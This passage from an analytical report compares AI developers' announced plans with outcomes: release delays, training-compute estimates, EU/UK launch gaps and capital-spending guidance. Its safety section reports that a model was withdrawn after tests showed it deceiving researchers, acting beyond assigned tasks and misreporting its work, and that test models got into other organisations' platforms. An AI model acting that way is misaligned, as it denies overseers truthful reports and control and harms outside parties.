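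The January 2025 article concluded from these delays that conventional training methods were reaching their limits. Grok 3 came out about six weeks later and GPT-5 that August, and developers have released much stronger models since. A delay of a month or two is weak evidence about the limits of a technology, because many ordinary things can cause it.

Software work can delay a release. Musk said in November 2026 that xAI had thrown out two existing software packages and rewritten in C and C++ the programs that handle reinforcement learning and run the finished model. This "took some extra time", he wrote in a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. The example answers used to teach the model to follow instructions also needed a lot of cleaning. In mid-September he had said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. By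 10 November it had finished pre-training, the long first stage, but was still in reinforcement learning. "Finish training" can mean either stage, so he may have met his own date even though the model was not close to release. On 29 November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a company newsletter, Grok 4.8 was still in reported beta testing with no release date.

No source for the ten models attributes a delay to a hardware shortage. That probably reflects what companies choose to disclose more than the actual causes of delays. Musk had said Grok 3 would be trained on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so a delay in building the cluster would have delayed the model.

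Safety is the newest cause in the table. Gangwar, relying on press reports, writes that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the claim that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to all three accounts, testing stopped a release that was weeks away.

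OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems in 2026, after test versions of its models had got into other organisations' online platforms. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. It is impossible to say how much delay this caused, because OpenAI had not given a public date for the models it was training. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out within about two months of the cancellation.

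Delays caused by safety problems should worry forecasters more than their small number suggests. A developer short of chips usually knows months ahead and can allow for it when naming a release date. A bad safety test result comes late, after the company has made its plans and perhaps announced them. A pause also affects all of the company's advanced models at once, so the errors in its stated plans will all be in the same direction. A forecaster who had studied only the delays of 2024 and 2025 would have had no reason to allow for any of this.

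Rivals' launches are the hardest cause to establish. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came just days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Companies may have hurried to match each other, or several may have been ready at the same time of year. No model in the table has a documented delay caused by a competitor. Competitors do seem to affect when executives make promises. Musk gave his first date for Grok 5 on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, in reply to a post about that model, according to The Fly's *Musk says xAI's Grok 5 to be out before end of 2025*.

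### Later in Europe than in the United States

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a much larger dataset to examine a different kind of delay, in which models reach the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK.

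These figures don't measure whether developers kept to their plans. They measure delays relative to the American launch, so a model released in every country a year behind schedule would count as on time. Some gaps may reflect a company's original plan to launch later in Europe. The dataset excludes models that were never released, such as Claude 3.5 Opus, and it also leaves out xAI.

Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. Waiting times also depended on how people used the model. When Claude 3 Opus was the highest-scoring model on a widely used index, Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but programmers in Europe could use it through Anthropic's API from the same day as Americans. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

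GovAI lists 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributes 56 (82%) mainly to regulation. The 68 evidently count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, so a model that was late in both appears twice. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of compute, missing language support or a product that was not ready, and the remaining three have no stated main cause. The researchers worked from public sources, so these attributions depend partly on what companies said about themselves, and companies have some reason to blame regulators for delays that might have happened anyway.

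Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data, and models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. The headline of Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, makes this contrast sound firmer than it is, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Markeviciute (2026) opens *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* by claiming that data protection rules left 11% of releases delayed or blocked, but that figure covers all causes.

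The gap has narrowed. In the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI offers several explanations, including that the companies' compliance departments had improved and that regulators had by then explained how the law applies. Some models, such as Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations through trusted-access programmes, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and the widely available Fable. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does. For someone in Brussels planning when a model will need testing, the American launch date is now a fairly good guide, except for models whose release Washington restricts.

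### Announcing early on purpose

The missed dates so far could all be honest mistakes. But software companies have a long history of announcing products well before they are ready, and the trade calls a product that comes very late or never "vaporware". Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) concluded in *Truth or Consequences* that some software firms made early announcements deliberately, to discourage rivals from entering their market. A company deciding whether to build a competing product has to guess how good the incumbent's next version will be and when it will arrive, so an impressive announcement may persuade it to invest elsewhere. Customers may also put off buying a rival's existing product.

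The same motives exist in AI, though the motive to persuade customers to wait is probably weaker. A business that bought an expensive software package was stuck with it for years, so it had good reason to wait for a better one. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot can use the best one today and switch when a better one appears. Promises about future models probably influence investors, recruits and suppliers more, because their decisions are harder to reverse.

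Two cases in the table look most like deliberate early announcements. Meta publicly claimed that Behemoth beat its competitors' models while outsiders could not use it, and Musk named his date for Grok 5 within hours of a rival's launch. Optimism could also explain both. Musk's record counts against the idea that his dates deter rivals, who would have to believe them. The January 2025 article on Grok 3 described his timetables as "often unrealistic at best" before he had given any date for Grok 5.

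Public release dates alone can't show whether a company misled the public or was too optimistic, because the model is late in either case. A regulator could tell the difference if it had the company's confidential plan for the same model. If a company announces a December release but tells the regulator in the same week that it expects to finish training in February, it knows the public date is false. If it gives December to both and releases the model in March, its private forecast was wrong too. Officials who saw the 2024 survey answers may have been able to make this comparison for a few models that year.

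## Planned and actual training compute

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so checking a compute plan usually means comparing the developer's planned figure with an outsider's estimate. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch lists 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but it cites a total announced directly by the developer for only one, Inflection-2.

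Developers also state their plans in different units. Musk gave a chip count for Grok 3 and a parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside a model) for Grok 5. Anthropic gave investors a rough number of FLOP, and an OpenAI engineer spoke of a tenfold increase.

### From chips to FLOP

If outsiders know which chips a developer used and for how long, they can multiply four numbers, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains:

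training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real run reaches. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Take Musk's plan to train Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, give a matching figure for the same cluster, Colossus, after xAI had doubled it: 200,000 chips with a combined peak of 2.0 × 10^20 per second. Assume 40% utilisation and 90 days of training, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

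100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Musk supplied only the first of these numbers, and the result moves in proportion to each of the others.

| Change to the example | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 |
| Only 80,000 chips are working | 2.5 |
| Utilisation is 25% | 1.9 |
| Utilisation is 62% | 4.8 |
| Training lasts 60 days | 2.1 |
| Training lasts 120 days | 4.1 |
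| The developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 6.2 |

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a utilisation range for large runs from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system. Errors in the inputs multiply. With 80,000 chips, 25% utilisation and 60 days, the total is 1.0 × 10^26 operations, and with 100,000 chips, 62% utilisation and 120 days, it is 6.4 × 10^26. An outsider who knew only Musk's chip count could therefore be fairly sure that the run would pass the American reporting threshold of 10^26, but not whether it would pass it narrowly or by a factor of six.

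The 8-bit row covers a discrepancy caused by how operations are counted. Epoch AI counts every operation as one, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double its total on the same chips in the same time. If a developer planned in 16-bit operations and reported in 8-bit ones, the realisation ratio would be 2 for a run that went exactly as intended.

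### The error that estimators claim

When a developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data, Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations rather than from chips and training time. For a typical language model, the count is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Counting operations avoids having to guess the chips' utilisation.

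When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. Its researchers tested the method by leaving out the known models one at a time and estimating their compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

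Epoch AI's 90% interval for a training compute estimate extends a factor of 3 in either direction if the estimate is graded "confident", 10 if "likely" and about 31 if "speculative". A "confident" estimate of 3.1 × 10^26 therefore has an interval of 1.0 to 9.3 × 10^26. If a developer planned a run of that size and carried out half of it, outsiders probably couldn't detect the shortfall. The European Commission could, because its guidelines allow only a 30% margin of error, but it doesn't publish the figures.

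### Grok: chips, multiples and parameters

Musk said that xAI had trained Grok 2 on around 20,000 H100s and would need 100,000 for Grok 3, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100*. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI switched on a cluster of that size over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, after 122 days of work. The realisation ratio, measured in chips, was 1.

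Musk later announced that xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3 with ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. xAI used five times as many chips, so the run must also have lasted about twice as long or used the chips more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten times that is 3.0 × 10^26, almost exactly the result of the worked example, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26. Part of the gap could come from training after pre-training, which Musk's multiple left out, and part could be error. The higher figure is physically possible, since 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it in 133 days, and 168 days passed between the cluster's launch and the model's release.

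xAI appears to have met or exceeded its plan, but the estimates for both models draw on statements by xAI and Musk, which weakens the evidence. If Musk exaggerated, the planned and "actual" figures would both be too high and would still match.

Chip counts predicted the next model's training compute less well. xAI doubled its Colossus cluster before it released Grok 4 in July 2025, but Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only a tenth more than Grok 3. It also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which 200,000 chips could supply in 51 days. Together, the FLOP and H100-hour estimates imply a utilisation of about 56%, which is high in the usual range. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague" and that its own estimate includes an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3, so the small increase may not be real.

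Musk did not give a number of chips or FLOP for Grok 5. He told investors that it would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That is not enough to calculate the training compute, because the formula above also needs the amount of training data and counts only the parameters used for each token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. For example, training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP if the model uses every parameter for each token, and 3.6 × 10^25 if it uses a tenth of them.

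The parameter counts are also hard to compare. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that xAI had finished training Grok V9-Medium, a 1.5-trillion-parameter model about three times the size of the one then in use. That implies the older model had roughly half a trillion parameters, but Musk had implied 3 trillion for Grok 4. Perhaps xAI had moved its users to a smaller model in between. In July 2026 Musk said Grok 4.6 had 2 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). xAI released that model in August, at a third of the size he had planned for Grok 5.

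### Anthropic's 10^25

Anthropic told investors in 2023 that its next frontier model would need on the order of 10^25 FLOP and about a billion dollars of spending over 18 months, according to press reports that April. By the end of those 18 months, in October 2024, Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates were trained with 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP respectively.

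"On the order of" 10^25 covers roughly 0.3 to 3 × 10^25, so Opus falls inside the plan and Sonnet slightly above it. Both estimates come from test scores, and they are too high if Anthropic got more ability out of each operation than other developers did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At about $2 per H100-hour, the price used in the Grok 4 estimate, and 40% utilisation, $30 million to $50 million buys between 2.2 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees fairly well with the estimate from test scores.

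Anthropic did roughly what it said it would, but the plan was easy to meet because it aimed for the scale of a model that already existed. GPT-4, whose training compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, came out a month before the press reports. Few outsiders could have known at the time that the planned scale matched GPT-4's, because OpenAI had not published a figure.

The billion dollars was 20 to 30 times the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet and presumably had to cover experiments, staff and other models too, so it cannot serve as a second measure of the same run. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dividing a billion dollars by the price of chips would have overestimated the size of the next model many times over.

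### GPT-4.5 and the model that was supposed to be bigger

Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" with that model and had to spread the training run over several clusters because no single one was big enough. Tootoonchian was looking back, so his account is weaker evidence of a plan than a dated announcement would be.

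If the jump was in compute over GPT-4, the target was about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, a realisation ratio of 0.3. But its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which raises the ratio to 0.7. Epoch AI's figures are therefore consistent with GPT-4.5 either falling far short of the target or nearly reaching it.

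The expectation for GPT-5 came from people outside OpenAI. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and they extended the trend. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A run of that size would occupy some 320,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that all of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024 was equivalent to about 386,000 H100s. Needing most of the company's chips for one run would have been a reason to doubt the trend.

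Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. The method based on test scores can't be used here because it does not cover "reasoning" models like GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI instead bases its judgment on what OpenAI had learned to do since it planned GPT-4.5.

Until recently, developers of most large language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage in which they improve the pre-trained model, partly through reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost very little because post-training was so small. By a rough estimate, a developer using the new methods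 could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training and match a model built with the old methods for $200 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and post-training data than it had, and Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own. So it seems to have done as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The article adds that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at "GPT-5". If so, OpenAI carried out its big run under a different name, and anyone who scored the plan by name would have mistaken the later, smaller run for the big one.

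### What a question about the largest run misses

OpenAI's total compute did not shrink along with its flagship training run. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, though it calls the figures uncertain. Epoch AI also reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. In 2025, research and development took roughly half of the total and serving users took the other half.

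The same chips can do all of these jobs, and a company can reassign them much faster than it can buy more. The table illustrates how this affects a survey of plans, using a hypothetical developer with 400,000 chips. It gives the average number of chips on each job over one quarter.

| Job | Planned chips | Actual chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the next model | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on that model | 20,000 | 60,000 |
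| Experiments | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Serving users | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The realisation ratio is 0.3 if the survey asked about the largest pre-training run, 0.55 if it asked about all of the model's training, and 1 if it asked about all the company's compute. The first ratio alone would suggest that the developer had cut back sharply, although it had actually found a way to improve its model with less compute and had more customers to serve. A survey needs to ask about each use of compute separately to distinguish a cutback from a shift in how compute is used.

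Some compute belongs in more than one category. A developer may use a large model to generate training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute spent on the large one.

Spending can also shift back toward larger training runs. By one estimate in the same article, developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training becomes $200 million in eight months, as much as the old pre-training cost. The article therefore forecast that the savings would run out within about a year and that training runs would grow again. A plan from early 2024 would have missed the fall in training compute, and a mid-2025 plan that assumed runs would stay small could have missed the recovery.

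Some of a company's chips may end up training and running a rival's models instead of its own. According to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, Musk said that the first 550,000 chips for Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, were coming soon. SpaceX, xAI's owner, has since begun renting some of its capacity to other developers, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 from June 2026.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute more precisely than the compute used in any single training run. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents, so the top is less than twice the bottom. In the best grade of estimate for a training run, the top of the range is nine times the bottom. A forecaster who wants to check developers' answers will therefore learn more by asking about total capacity as well as the next run, even if the run is what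 a safety regulator cares about.

### The models of 2026

The only public figure on the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a chip count. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, which does not include the chip model or the length of the training run. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The newer Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast and would perform 7.8 × 10^26.

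This is enough for a rough test of the 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction probably held, because even with the higher of the two figures for GPT-4.5, 1.4 × 10^26, it would be false only if Astra's run lasted less than six weeks on the slower chips.

Astra looks small against the longer trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, that pace leads to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Even 100,000 Blackwell chips would need almost two years to reach that. If Huang's number is right, either the largest runs are no longer growing that fast or another company did the largest one. Astra's run would also have used only 6% to 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

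Less information is available about the other leading models of 2026. xAI has given parameter counts for its recent Grok models but not their training compute in FLOP. An Epoch AI overview page, which may be out of date, still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. As of 3 December 2026, none of Epoch AI's ten newest posts has a title indicating a training compute estimate for a 2026 model. One of them reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but its summary doesn't include the amount spent on training any particular Claude model.

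Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with Grok 3 as the first. The models needed to check this projection are already in use, but nobody outside the companies can count how many passed the threshold without estimates of their training compute.

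## Business investment plans and the spending guidance of AI's largest buyers

Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a developer used, but listed companies must publish their capital expenditure (capex), the amount they spend on buildings and equipment. Many also tell investors in advance how much they expect to spend, so capex is one of the few areas where anyone can compare an AI company's stated plan with the reported result. Statistical offices have made the same comparison for whole economies for decades, and their records show how such plans usually turn out.

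### How Australia scores its businesses' plans

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (2021) surveys a random sample of about 10,000 businesses every quarter and adds companies with large budgets that the sample might miss. The survey leaves out farming and government. CME Group (2025), which runs futures exchanges, says it covers around 60% of the country's business investment.

Each business reports what it spent in the quarter just ended, what it expects to spend in the near future, and what it expects to spend over a longer period after that. The ABS combines these figures into seven successive estimates for each financial year (July to June). Estimate 1 comes out about four months before the year begins and contains only expected spending. From Estimate 4 onwards, actual spending gradually replaces the expected amounts, and Estimate 7 is the actual total. The ABS divides Estimate 7 by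 each of the others to get six realisation ratios.

The table works through 2025–26, the latest complete year. Amounts are in billions of Australian dollars.

| Estimate | Survey quarter | Contents | Amount | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | 12 months expected | 148.0 | 1.42 |
| 2 | March 2025 | 12 months expected | 155.9 | 1.35 |
| 3 | June 2025 | 12 months expected | 174.8 | 1.20 |
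| 4 | September 2025 | 3 months actual, 9 expected | 191.3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | December 2025 | 6 months actual, 6 expected | 199.3 | 1.05 |
| 6 | March 2026 | 9 months actual, 3 expected | 207.6 | 1.01 |
| 7 | June 2026 | 12 months actual | 210.0 | 1.00 |

Estimate 1 appears in investingLive's *Australian Q3 headline capex -0.2% q/q (expected +0.8%)*. Estimates 2 and 3 are in Metals Mine's *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, March 2025* (2025) and its June 2025 counterpart. Newsquawk, a financial news service, reported Estimates 4 and 5 together and Estimates 6 and 7 together. The ratios are calculated from these first-published figures, and the ABS's own will differ a little because it revises its data. For example, CME Group reported a rise of 1.6% from Estimate 5 to Estimate 6, while the table implies 4.2%. The ABS had probably revised Estimate 5 upwards by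 then, which would lower its ratio from 1.05 to about 1.03.

Taken at face value, Australian businesses' plans in early 2025 pointed to spending in 2025–26 that was 19% below the A$183.4 billion then estimated for 2024–25. Spending instead rose by 11.3%, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June* (2026). Businesses ended up spending 42% more than they had planned.

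Early plans in this survey are usually too low. CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure*, a page from a company that sells economic data, gives the realisation ratio of Estimate 1 for the 32 years to 2020. The median was 1.265, the lowest was 0.97 in 2013 and the highest was 1.59 in 2006. Multiplying the A$148.0 billion estimate by the median gives A$187.2 billion, which is 11% too low, compared with 30% for the uncorrected estimate. But the lowest and highest ratios would have given forecasts of A$144 billion and A$235 billion. The ABS advises more caution where past ratios have varied widely, and singles out the early estimates.

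### Why the ABS stopped correcting the plans itself

For some years the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) published a corrected forecast, multiplying each new estimate by the average realisation ratio of the previous five years. It dropped the series in 2009 and explained why in *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009).

Realisation ratios rise and fall with the economy because companies underestimate how much they will raise spending when business improves and how much they will cut it when business worsens. A five-year average reflects conditions about two and a half years earlier, so it is too low as a boom begins and too high as a slump begins. A mining boom in the mid-2000s pushed up the ratios, and the average still included them after they no longer applied. As a result, the corrected forecast kept rising, at an increasing rate, when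 spending on equipment began to fall. A forecast using only the previous year's ratio reacted faster but made the same mistake.

The ABS still thought the average ratio was reliable in periods of moderate growth. It now publishes every past ratio and lets users choose which to use. It also noticed that spending on equipment was more volatile than spending on buildings, possibly because a company can change an equipment order faster than a construction project. AI developers spend heavily on both, and chips are the part they can change quickly.

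Australia may be repeating the experience with data centres. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Data centre investment drives new capital expenditure* (2026), server racks and processing equipment drove the growth in the March quarter of 2026. Equipment spending in information media and telecommunications, the industry group that includes much of this work, tripled in that quarter and fell by 53% in the next, which left it about 40% above its level at the end of 2025. With swings this large, a few large deliveries arriving in July instead of June can noticeably change a whole year's ratio.

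In August 2026 businesses raised their plans for 2026–27 by 15.5%, to roughly A$200 billion, and the ABS again gave data centres as a main reason, along with renewable energy. Multiplying that by 1.20, the ratio for the same estimate a year earlier, gives a forecast of A$241 billion. If the data centre boom slows before June 2027, that forecast will be too high for the same reason the ABS's own forecasts were after the mining boom.

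### What American investment plans predicted

The US Commerce Department ran a similar survey of spending on plant and equipment for decades. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) used it to study investment from 1948 to 1993. The plans explained more than three-quarters of the variation in annual inflation-adjusted growth of total business investment. With planned growth as the only predictor, that corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.87, much higher than the roughly 0.6 that METR found for programmers forecasting their own tasks.

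This is good evidence that the people who control budgets know something about next year's spending. Like the programmers' correlation, it doesn't show whether the amounts they planned were accurate. The result also covers the whole economy, where companies' errors cancel out more than they would among a handful of AI developers.

In the working-paper version, Lamont (1999) also looked at the gap between planned and actual spending within the year. Across the whole economy, the gap was essentially unrelated to that year's stock returns but tended to be larger when profits were high. Companies seem to exceed their plans when they earn more, not simply when their stock rises.

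Investment plans also depend partly on companies' forecasts of their own profits. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) found, using a quarterly Duke University survey of chief financial officers, that the officers' expectations of earnings growth explained both planned and actual investment well. The officers tended to extrapolate from past earnings, so their forecast errors were partly predictable. Plans made after several good years may therefore be too high when the good years end, even if plans were too low during those years.

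### Meta's guidance and what it spent

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest buyers of AI equipment, and all of them give investors some guidance on future spending. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so the first half of its 2026 financial year overlaps with the other companies' 2025. Meta's guidance is the easiest to score for accuracy because it covers a calendar year and gives a range in dollars, which the company updates with its quarterly results. The range includes purchases of property and equipment plus principal repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

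The table compares Meta's guidance ranges with its actual spending, in billions of US dollars. The ratio uses the midpoint of each range. Where the year's total is not available, the second-to-last column gives Meta's latest range, and the ratio compares the two midpoints.

| Year | When Meta gave the range | Range | Actual or latest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | first half of 2023 | 30–33 | 27–29 (October 2023) | 0.89 |
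| 2024 | October 2023 | 30–35 | 39.2 | 1.21 |
| 2025 | before October 2025 | 66–72 | 72.2 | 1.05 |
| 2025 | October 2025 | 70–72 | 72.2 | 1.02 |
| 2026 | January 2026 | 115–135 | 135–145 (October 2026) | 1.12 |
| 2026 | July 2026 | 130–145 | 135–145 (October 2026) | 1.02 |

Meta (2023) gave the opening range for 2024, and Newsday (2025) reported both 2025 ranges. In January 2026, Meta (2026) published the actual figures for 2024 and 2025 and its opening range for 2026. The July and October ranges come from Meta (2026).

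Only the October 2023 and January 2026 rows test the opening guidance for a year, and in both cases it was too low. In 2024, Meta spent 21% more than the midpoint of its first range and 12% more than the top. For 2026, the bottom of the October range equals the top of the January one, so Meta now expects to spend at least the maximum it gave in January. The two opening ranges extended only about 8% either side of their midpoints, and a forecaster should not read them as covering 90% of likely outcomes.

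The 2023 row shows that guidance can also be too high. Meta cut its range to $27–30 billion in mid-2023 and lowered the top again in October. According to Converge Digest (2023), Meta cited savings, especially on non-AI servers, and project and delivery delays that pushed spending into 2024. The delays can't explain why Meta overshot its 2024 guidance, because it gave that guidance after announcing them and had presumably allowed for the extra spending.

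The plans look more accurate when judged on total spending than on growth. Assuming 2023 spending was $28 billion, the middle of the last range, Meta planned to increase spending by 16% in 2024 and increased it by 40%. For 2026 it planned an increase of 73% at the midpoint, and its October range implies 94%. Much of each year's spending repeats the year before, so a plan can come within 20% of the total and still miss more than half of the increase, as Meta's 2024 plan did.

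Meta was still better informed than outsiders. Newsday reported in October 2025 that analysts were forecasting $97 billion for 2026. The article calls this "expenses", but it must mean capital spending, since Meta's total expenses were already above that in 2025. Three months later, the midpoint of Meta's own guidance was $125 billion. Compared with the October 2026 midpoint of $140 billion, the analysts were $43 billion too low and Meta was $15 billion too low, though Meta's estimate came later.

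Assuming that Meta's spending will grow at the previous year's rate has worked about as well as the company's guidance for 2026, but badly for 2025. Meta's spending grew by 84% in 2025. The same growth in 2026 would bring it to $133 billion, which is closer to Meta's latest range than its January guidance was. But applying 2024's growth rate of 40% to 2025 would have predicted $55 billion, and Meta actually spent $72 billion.

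Correcting Meta's guidance with its own record does not help much yet. Multiplying the January 2026 midpoint by the 2024 ratio of 1.21 gives $151 billion, which is above the top of the October range. The uncorrected midpoint was $15 billion too low, and the corrected one is $11 billion too high. One completed year is too little data to tell how much of the 21% gap was bias and how much was noise.

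Late revisions look more accurate than they are, because most of the year is already over. By October 2025 Meta had spent $50.1 billion, so its full-year forecast of $70–72 billion implied $19.9–21.9 billion for the last quarter. It spent $22.1 billion. The ratio of actual spending to the midpoint of the forecast was 1.06 for the last quarter, compared with 1.02 for the whole year. The ABS notes that its own ratios can also be calculated for the expected part alone. That would be the better way to judge its later estimates too.

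The result can also depend on the definition of capex. Meta's 2025 spending was just above the October range with lease payments included and just below it, at $69.7 billion, without them. Counting the full value of each lease when it begins would give a third figure. None of these figures includes computers rented from a cloud provider, which Meta records as an ordinary expense and expected to add to its costs in 2026. If a developer rents chips because it can't get its own data centre finished, its capex falls short of plan, but its compute may not. Capex also includes offices and servers unrelated to AI, and excludes cancelled chip orders and data centres that a company announced but never built.

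### Caution, prices or growing demand

Companies may give low figures because investors dislike spending. Meta's share price dropped in October 2025 after it reported its results and raised the bottom of its spending range, and Newsday found shareholders more worried about the spending than analysts were. An executive who expected that reaction might well start low and raise the figure during the year. The drop is weak evidence for this, though, because the same results included a tax charge that took Meta's effective tax rate to 87% and wiped out most of its profit for the quarter.

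The Australian survey is evidence against investor caution as the main explanation. Businesses answer the ABS in private, and the ABS publishes only totals, so they have no share price to protect when they respond. In a typical year, their early plans are still too low. Estimate 3, which the ABS collects just after the financial year has started, had a ratio of 1.20 for 2025–26, close to the 1.21 for Meta's opening guidance for 2024. The similarity may be a coincidence, but Australian businesses underestimated their spending by this much even though they had no investors to reassure.

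In its January 2026 release, Meta warns that its forecasts are "only predictions and may differ materially from actual results" and that it has no obligation to update them. Such warnings help protect a company from shareholders who sue over a wrong forecast. Because they cover forecasts that are too high as well as too low, they explain why a company feels able to publish an uncertain figure better than they explain why the figure is low. Legal caution might lower guidance somewhat if executives thought that spending less than promised was riskier than spending more, but Meta's cut in 2023 suggests that it was willing to lower its guidance openly.

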